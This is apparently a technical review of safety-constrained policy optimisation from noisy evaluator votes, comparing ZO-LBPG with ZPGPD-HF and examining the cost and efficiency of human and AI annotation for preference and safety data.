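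| Method | Evaluators per query | Steps that broke a constraint | Worst margin | Worst margin of an altered copy | Final reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 64 | 0% | +0.081 | +0.052 | 0.58 |
| ZO-LBPG | 8 | 0% | +0.127 | +0.048 | 0.93 |
| ZPGPD-HF | 64 | 66.6% | −0.118 | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| ZPGPD-HF | 8 | 68.9% | −0.179 | −0.242 | 0.18 |

ZO-LBPG never broke a constraint in either setting, so here the extra votes improved helpfulness rather than safety. It closed 60% of the initial reward gap of 1.44 with low noise and 35% with high noise. We can't tell how much of that difference came from the panels, because no run changed M alone. In the high-noise setting, M was eight times smaller, and the number of pairs and trajectories was four times smaller. When Chen and colleagues doubled the number of pairs with 64 evaluators, the gap fell from 0.58 to 0.48, so batch size probably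 explains part of the difference.

The barrier itself accounts for little of the lost reward, because a policy that fully maximised the barrier objective in this problem would have a gap of at most mη, or 0.15. The rest comes from the lower estimates of the margins and the short steps, which may have left training unfinished after 2,000 steps.

More votes made ZPGPD-HF little safer. With eight times as many evaluators and four times as many pairs, it still broke a constraint at about two-thirds of its steps. Generating its paired trajectories from the same random numbers reduced that share only from 66.6% to 64.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute the violations to the oscillation of λ, which better gradient estimates don't stop. Still, ZPGPD-HF's average margin in the second half of training was close to zero, as its theory predicts.

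The violation rates look worse than they are because the best safe policy lies exactly on three constraint boundaries, so a policy that hovers near it will often be slightly over at least one. If each margin were negative half the time, independently of the others, 87.5% of steps would break a constraint. The rate also depended on tuning. The settings Chen and colleagues tried broke constraints at 33% to 83% of steps, and they chose the one whose average margin was closest to zero.

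A simpler remedy might be to give ZPGPD-HF a stricter threshold than necessary. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) reports a test of this with two other primal-dual methods, which received explicit scores. With the threshold raised by 0.1, their policies stopped violating the original constraint after a finite period of training. ZPGPD-HF's worst margin was −0.18, so raising its thresholds by 0.2 might have prevented most violations while giving up less reward than ZO-LBPG did. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, and a stricter threshold would not guarantee safety early in training.

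### The language-model test

For a more realistic test, Chen and colleagues used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model. They froze the model and trained only eight added parameters, which control how strongly its internal activations shift in directions that separate safe responses from unsafe ones, or more helpful responses from less helpful ones. They found these directions by comparing existing responses in the dataset. When they chose directions without using those comparisons, changing the parameters barely affected helpfulness or safety.

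Chen and colleagues used simulated evaluators instead of people. They scored each response with reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project and rescaled the scores to between 0 and 5. For each query, 256 simulated evaluators then voted according to the Bradley-Terry model. Each step used 512 comparison pairs and 1,024 responses for absolute judgments, and a run of 300 steps took about 157 million votes. Both methods had three runs, all starting from a margin of about 0.89.

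| Method | Steps with a negative estimated margin | Worst estimated margin | Helpfulness over the last 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.025 | 2.74 |
| ZPGPD-HF | 43.5% | −0.512 | 2.94 |
| Helpfulness only, no constraint | 91.7% | −1.029 | 3.52 |

ZO-LBPG raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74, while its margin shrank and settled near 0.17. That is roughly one confidence width from the boundary, because the barrier uses only the lower estimate of the margin. A more precise estimate would let the policy move closer to the boundary and become more helpful.

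The margins in the table are estimates with a standard error of about 0.05. At 31.3% of its steps, ZPGPD-HF's margin was negative by more than two standard errors, so noise can't explain most of its violations. ZO-LBPG's worst margin was only half a standard error above zero, so the policy may have been unsafe at that step, although the lowest of 900 noisy estimates is more likely to be too low than too high. The evidence on the altered copies is weaker. Chen and colleagues measured only the copies' average margin at each step, so an individual copy could have been unsafe.

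A developer who cares only about the finished model could instead run ZPGPD-HF and keep one of its safe policies. Those policies had an average helpfulness of 2.86, still higher than ZO-LBPG's 2.74. But the developer would have to choose using noisy margin estimates, and the policies that look safest often have overestimated margins. Fresh votes on the chosen policy would correct for any overestimate.

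### Whether the guarantee covers these tests

Under the theorem, all policies stay safe with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of steps and δ is the permitted chance of a bad estimate at each step. In the synthetic test, T was 2,000 and δ was 0.05, so this lower bound is −99. In the language-model test, it is −29. Neither bound is useful, because a probability can't be negative. A 95% guarantee over 2,000 steps would require a δ of 0.000025, which would make the random-error part of the widths only about 50% larger.

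The widths are a bigger problem because they include the very loose bound on the bias. Even with 64 evaluators, that bound is over 300 times the largest possible margin in the synthetic problem, so the lower estimate would never be positive and an algorithm using these widths could not start. Chen and colleagues instead measured how much the scores varied between trajectories, multiplied the resulting standard error by about 2.5, and added a small allowance for the unseen remainder of each trajectory. They left out the bias term.

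This omission matters when panels are small. With eight evaluators, a trajectory 0.5 points above the threshold gets an average score of 0.68, and one 2 points above gets 3.77. Suppose four of five trajectories are 0.5 points below the threshold and the fifth is 2 points above it. The true margin is zero, but the estimate averages +0.21. With 64 evaluators, it averages less than +0.01.

In this example, the empirical width happens to cover the bias with 512 trajectories, as in the high-noise runs. The width is about 0.29, so the lower estimate averages −0.08. But if the team judged 2,048 trajectories with the same eight evaluators, the width would shrink to 0.15 and the lower estimate would rise to +0.06, so the algorithm would treat a policy with no margin as safe. Adding trajectories without adding evaluators can therefore make the method less cautious than it should be.

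The synthetic problem probably didn't have such lopsided trajectories. If they were all within about a point of the threshold and fairly evenly spread, using eight evaluators would inflate a margin by roughly a third. That would weaken the barrier, but a step can use up only half of the lower estimate, so it still couldn't use up the whole true margin. This would explain why the runs with eight evaluators stayed safe, but ten successful runs on one problem don't show that panels of eight are safe in general.

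With 256 evaluators, as in the language-model test, the bias is at most about 0.03 for any response, much smaller than the confidence width. A team with smaller panels could check for bias by recalculating the margin from random halves of each panel. If the estimate changes noticeably, the full panel is probably too small as well.

Neither the theorem nor the empirical widths account for errors that evaluators share. If all evaluators overrated safety by 0.2 points, the estimated margin in the language-model test could settle at 0.17 when the true margin was −0.03. Chen and colleagues also gave the algorithm the exact link function behind the simulated votes and set M_V to five times the largest curvature they measured. With real evaluators, a team would have to estimate both from noisy votes.

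## What votes cost and where to spend them

The comparison between more evaluators and more queries assumed that a team pays only for queries and votes. A full budget also has to cover recruiting, training and checking evaluators, and the time spent waiting for their answers:

$$\text{total}=N\,(c_q+M\,c_v)+F+D$$

The first term is the cost given earlier for N queries with M votes each, where c_q is the cost of producing a query and c_v is the price of a vote. F covers recruitment, training and quality checks. D is the cost of delay, for example when researchers and rented computers sit idle.

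### The price of a vote

Liu and colleagues paid $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Simpler tasks cost about as much as the low end of that range. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports $0.083 per label for crowdworkers judging whether TikTok comments were hate speech. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowdworkers together cost £0.41 per example, or about $0.18 per worker.

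The price of a vote depends mostly on hourly pay and speed. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people fact-checked sentences written by Google's Gemini models at 25.2 ratings per hour. The hate-speech study paid £9 an hour, plus a platform fee of one third. At those rates, each fact-check would cost about $0.64. An expert who charged $100 an hour and worked at the same speed would cost about $4 per vote.

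Red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into unsafe answers, costs more because someone has to write the attacks. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each sample in a 2022 project, which paid crowdworkers at least $60,000, cost $1.30 to $1.55. At Skywork's vote prices, the earlier formula for M* gives one to three safe-or-unsafe votes for a transcript that cost $1.30. A conversation generated by an open model costs about one cent, so one vote is enough.

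Fixed costs can be large in a small project. The hate-speech study spent $416 to collect 5,000 labels, with 23% of the money going to test and pilot phases and 25% to the platform's fee. The roughly 200 annotators for *HelpSteer* took a training course that ended with a test on 35 responses, which adds up to about 7,000 test annotations for a dataset of about 37,000 samples. If each of the two reviews per annotation costs as much as a vote, a reviewed label costs as much as three independent votes.

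Discarded votes also cost money. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2* that they and their vendor excluded about half of all annotations, so each one they kept cost about twice the price of a vote. A higher effective price per vote lowers M*, while fixed costs do not change M* but reduce the money available for everything else.

### The published designs in dollars

The table multiplies the number of votes in several designs by Skywork's lowest and highest prices. The papers don't report these dollar amounts, and the votes in the three ZO-LBPG runs came from simulated evaluators.

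| Design | Votes | Cost at $0.10 | Cost at $0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,207 | $3,000 | $21,000 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 3 to 5 votes per pair | 121,000 to 202,000 | $12,000 to $20,000 | $85,000 to $142,000 |
| BeaverTails-330k | 333,963 | $33,000 | $234,000 |
| ZO-LBPG, synthetic test with 8 evaluators | 41 million | $4.1 million | $29 million |
| ZO-LBPG, language model with 256 evaluators | 157 million | $16 million | $110 million |
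| ZO-LBPG, synthetic test with 64 evaluators | 1.3 billion | $131 million | $918 million |

Each step of Chen and colleagues' language-model run took 524,288 votes, even though the policy had only eight adjustable parameters. Those votes would cost $52,000 to $367,000 per step.

Delay would be an even bigger obstacle. Skywork's team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. At 3,000 a week, one step of the language-model run would take more than three years and the whole run about 1,000 years. A larger workforce would be faster, but at the pace of Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers, finishing one step a day would take about 2,600 people working eight-hour days. Unlike a dataset project, which can collect its votes in any order, ZO-LBPG needs all the votes from one step before it can produce the outputs for the next.

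### Adding evaluators when the first ones disagree

The simplest way to save votes is to stop collecting them once the result can't change. A team that asks two evaluators, and a third only if they disagree, gets the same labels as one that always takes a majority of three, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. With evaluators who are right 84% of the time, this takes 2.27 votes per query on average, 24% fewer than always asking three. For a majority of five, stopping as soon as one side has three votes takes 3.51 on average, 30% fewer than always asking five.

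Wang and colleagues used a similar rule for HelpSteer2. Three annotators rated each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points on a five-point scale. Responses received 3.41 ratings on average, so about one in five needed the two extra annotators. Giving every response five ratings would have taken 47% more votes.

The savings shrink when disagreement is common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about which response was better on about 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset, not counting disagreements where all of them saw a tie or only a slight difference. If the population is evenly split on a pair, extra votes will confirm the split but not settle it. The HelpSteer2 team removed about 10% of its samples because the ratings still differed too much, so any extra ratings on those samples added nothing to the dataset.

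Early stopping also distorts vote shares. Suppose 73% of people would choose response A, and a team asks a third person only when the first two disagree. The recorded share for A averages 76%, because the team records a pair of responses as unanimous whenever the first two people agree. A reward model trained on these shares would learn too strong a preference. Counting every vote equally in the training loss avoids this, because 73% of all the votes collected still favour A.

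### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a more general rule in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two hypotheses and stops once the votes favour one of them strongly enough. For a safe-or-unsafe label, it could work as follows:

1. Choose the hypotheses, for example that 73% of evaluators would call the response safe, or that only 27% would.
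2. Start with even odds between them.
3. After each "safe" vote, multiply the odds in favour of "safe" by 0.73/0.27, or 2.7. After each "unsafe" vote, divide by 2.7.
4. Stop when the odds reach 19 to 1 in either direction, which corresponds to 95% confidence.

Suppose the votes are safe, unsafe, safe, safe and safe. The odds in favor of "safe" after each vote are 2.7, 1, 2.7, 7.3 and 19.8, and the test stops after the fifth vote with the label "safe". In this example, the rule is to stop when one side leads by three votes. It is right 95% of the time and takes 5.9 votes on average, while an equally accurate fixed panel needs about 11.

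If the population actually splits 55 to 45, the same rule takes 8.8 votes on average but finds the majority only 65% of the time. Getting to 95% requires a lead of 15 votes, which takes about 136 votes on average, roughly half as many as a fixed panel needs.

*How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) proposes a rule that doesn't require a guess at the split. It stops after t votes if the lead is at least

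$$C\sqrt t-\epsilon t$$

where C controls how cautious the rule is and ε how soon it gives up on close questions. With C = 2 and ε = 0.1, only a unanimous vote can end the process after four votes. After 100 votes a lead of 10 is enough, and after 400 the process ends whatever the lead. When ε is zero, the expected number of votes grows with the inverse square of the majority's margin, as it does for a fixed panel, so halving the margin still takes about four times as many votes.

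*Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) extends Wald's test to choose who votes next, and sets a limit on labels per item, such as 10. The choice matters because evaluators with 90% accuracy need 2.4 votes on average to reach odds of 19 to 1, while evaluators with 60% accuracy need 37. The more accurate evaluators would therefore cost less overall even at 10 times the price per vote.

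All of these calculations assume that votes are independent. In the earlier example, evaluators are right 73% of the time but share one answer on a tenth of queries. If their votes were independent, a query that ends after three identical votes would have the wrong label 4.8% of the time. The shared answers raise this to 9.6%. The test always stops after three identical votes on the queries with shared answers, so a team that looks only at disagreements would never find the errors there.

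To find unanimous labels that are wrong because the evaluators share a misconception, the team could send a random sample of the unanimous queries to experts from outside the pool. If those experts don't share the misconception and find no mistakes in 300 queries, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unanimous labels are wrong. At $4 per vote, the check would cost $1,200.

### Relabelling old queries or labelling new ones

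A team can also use its next vote on a query that nobody has answered. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) compares this option with adding another vote to an answered query. The method trains a classifier on the labels collected so far, gives every example a confidence score, and collects one more label for each of the lowest-scoring examples. It then retrains the classifier and repeats.

The score estimates how likely the current best label is to be correct. For an example with K possible labels, it is

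$$s=\frac{w_{\text{model}}\,p_{\text{model}}+\bar w/K+\sum_j w_j\,p_j}{w_{\text{model}}+\bar w+\sum_j w_j}$$

Here p_model is the classifier's probability for the best label, and p_j is the probability implied by evaluator j's vote. The weights reflect how often the classifier matches the consensus labels and how often each evaluator agrees with the others. The term w̄/K, where w̄ is the average evaluator's weight, acts like one uninformative vote and keeps scores low for examples with few labels. An unlabelled example has no votes, so its score uses only the other two terms.

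For example, suppose the classifier is 80% sure that each of five responses is safe. The classifier has a weight of 1, each evaluator has a weight of 0.6, and a vote implies an 85% chance that the chosen label is right.

| Votes so far | Score |
|---|---|
| One "unsafe" | 0.54 |
| Three "safe", two "unsafe" | 0.61 |
| None | 0.69 |
| One "safe" | 0.73 |
| Five "safe" | 0.79 |

ActiveLab would first check the single vote that contradicts the classifier, then the split vote, and then label the new response. Goh and Mueller report that, on images and tabular data, it trained more accurate classifiers with far fewer annotations than many other methods. The scores leave out the cost of producing a new query, so the method suits projects that already have a large pool of unlabelled examples. As long as less certain examples remain, it also never returns to one that the evaluators and the classifier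 both confidently got wrong.

For preference data, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that choose a comparison and an evaluator together, picking the combination expected to give the most information about the reward model's weights. Many of these methods rely on an approximation around the current reward model, so they can choose uninformative comparisons when that model is poor.

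Another option is to give a few examples many votes and the rest only one. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, tested this on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They replaced 5,000 single-label examples in a much larger training set with 500 examples that had 10 labels each, and trained on those 500 last. On one test set, accuracy against the majority vote of 100 people rose from 60.4% to 69.1%, and the error in predicting the distribution of those votes (KL divergence) fell from 0.80 to 0.18. On a second test set, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 74.8%.

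Those gains are large for so few labels, but some of the improvement may come from training last on examples that resembled the test, rather than from repeated votes. The 500 examples came from the same collection as the test examples, while most of the single-label data came from elsewhere.

### Extra votes near the safety threshold

With ZO-LBPG, absolute judgments become more valuable as the policy approaches the safety threshold, because the method divides by the estimated margin.

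Chen and colleagues show that if the confidence width is at most one eighth of the smallest true margin, the algorithm's cautious estimate of the margin stays within a quarter of the true value. In their language-model test, the margin fell from about 0.89 to 0.17. The permitted width would fall from 0.11 to 0.02, which takes about 27 times as many judged responses if random error dominates, but they used the same number throughout. Absolute judgments made up half of the votes, so using a tenth as many in the early steps would cut the votes in those steps by 45%.

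This argument is about the policy's average margin and doesn't mean that each borderline response needs a large panel. A response just below the threshold lowers the average only slightly. For methods that convert vote shares into scores, the responses far from the threshold need the most evaluators, but early stopping would give them the fewest. Three "unsafe" votes in a row are enough to label a conversation, but not to determine whether it is three or six points below the threshold.

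### Dividing the work between people and AI judges

AI labels can be far cheaper than human ones. In the hate-speech study, GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. A human label cost 77 times as much. The strongest models cost more. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* estimates about $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, twice the price of one crowdworker's vote.

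Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI preference data at equal cost by training three open models on each. On helpfulness, AI data matched or beat human data at every budget tested from $100 to $1,000, but improvement levelled off after a few hundred dollars. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models did better than with any amount of AI data. On summarisation, human data remained worse than AI data at every budget. Mixing the two sources was generally worse than using the better one alone.

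An AI judge scored the results, which may have biased them in favour of AI data. The study also did not test safety. The comparison depends on the price of human labels, which Banerjee and colleagues set at $1.30 per sample. The most successful human data came from HelpSteer3, whose pairs have three to five votes each. At Skywork's prices, 10,000 of these pairs would cost between $3,000 and $35,000.

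Human raters can be more useful if they judge only the cases that are difficult for an AI. Jain and colleagues had an AI fact-checker judge each of 1,918 sentences 50 times and measured its confidence by how much its answers agreed. When confidence was 62% or lower, they used the human raters' majority vote instead of the AI's answer.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 | Accuracy on the 280 uncertain ones |
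|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Human majority | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| People on the 280, AI on the rest | 89.3% | 71.3% |

People needed to rate only 15% of the sentences. The gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences. The AI made about 125 errors on the 1,638 sentences that people would not have seen. Extra human votes improved accuracy less than they would have if raters' errors were independent. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, so a majority of five independent raters should be right about 90% of the time, but the actual majority, based on an average of 5.5 ratings, was right only 80.6% of the time.

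Showing people search results and quotations the AI found raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. The benefit of the evidence disappeared as raters gained experience, and the more leading forms of help made experienced raters less accurate.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, apply the same idea to preference data:

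1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from these labels.
2. The reward model scores the same pairs. Where it strongly agrees with the GPT-4o label, the label stays. Where it strongly disagrees, the method reverses the label without asking anyone.
3. People label some of the uncertain pairs in between.
4. A new reward model learns from the labels that now look reliable, with each human label counted several times, and the process repeats.

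When people labelled 6% of the pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the reward model's accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. At $0.70 per pair, labelling 6% of 100,000 pairs would cost $4,200, compared with $70,000 for all of them, not counting the AI labels and repeated training. A language model trained on the resulting labels beat its starting point in 58.1% of comparisons, against 55.7% with the full set of human labels and 49.2% with AI labels alone.

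An AI judge decided those comparisons too. The human labels came from existing datasets and were probably cleaner than new votes would be. A reward model can't predict random mistakes in test labels, so an accuracy near 90% would be hard to reach if those labels were as noisy as Anthropic's 63% agreement rate suggests. If new votes were noisier, counting each one several times would also multiply the mistakes.

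Skywork-Reward-V2 uses people mainly to guide and test the AI judges. Annotators could use search engines and AI tools, but had to make the final decision themselves. Their labels served as a test set for a reward model trained on AI labels. For each pair the reward model got wrong, the system found eight similar unlabelled pairs. When the reward model was right, the system found fewer pairs the more confident the model was. Several language models then labelled these pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the rest of the process ran without people.

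If the annotators kept up 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for all nine months, they produced roughly 78,000 to 117,000, at a cost of $8,000 to $82,000. Having people label all 26 million pairs in the final dataset would have cost $2.6 million to $18 million at the same prices.

Adding AI judges has diminishing returns too, because their errors are often correlated. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, use a small set of labelled examples to decide which judges to call. They add a judge only if it improves on the existing panel's predictions, and call some judges only for certain kinds of example. On JailbreakBench, a safety benchmark, this method averaged 2.29 calls per example and was right 85.3% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a simple panel of all seven judges. A more sophisticated way of combining all seven gave slightly better probability estimates,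 with an average squared error of 0.107 instead of 0.109, but needed three times as many calls.
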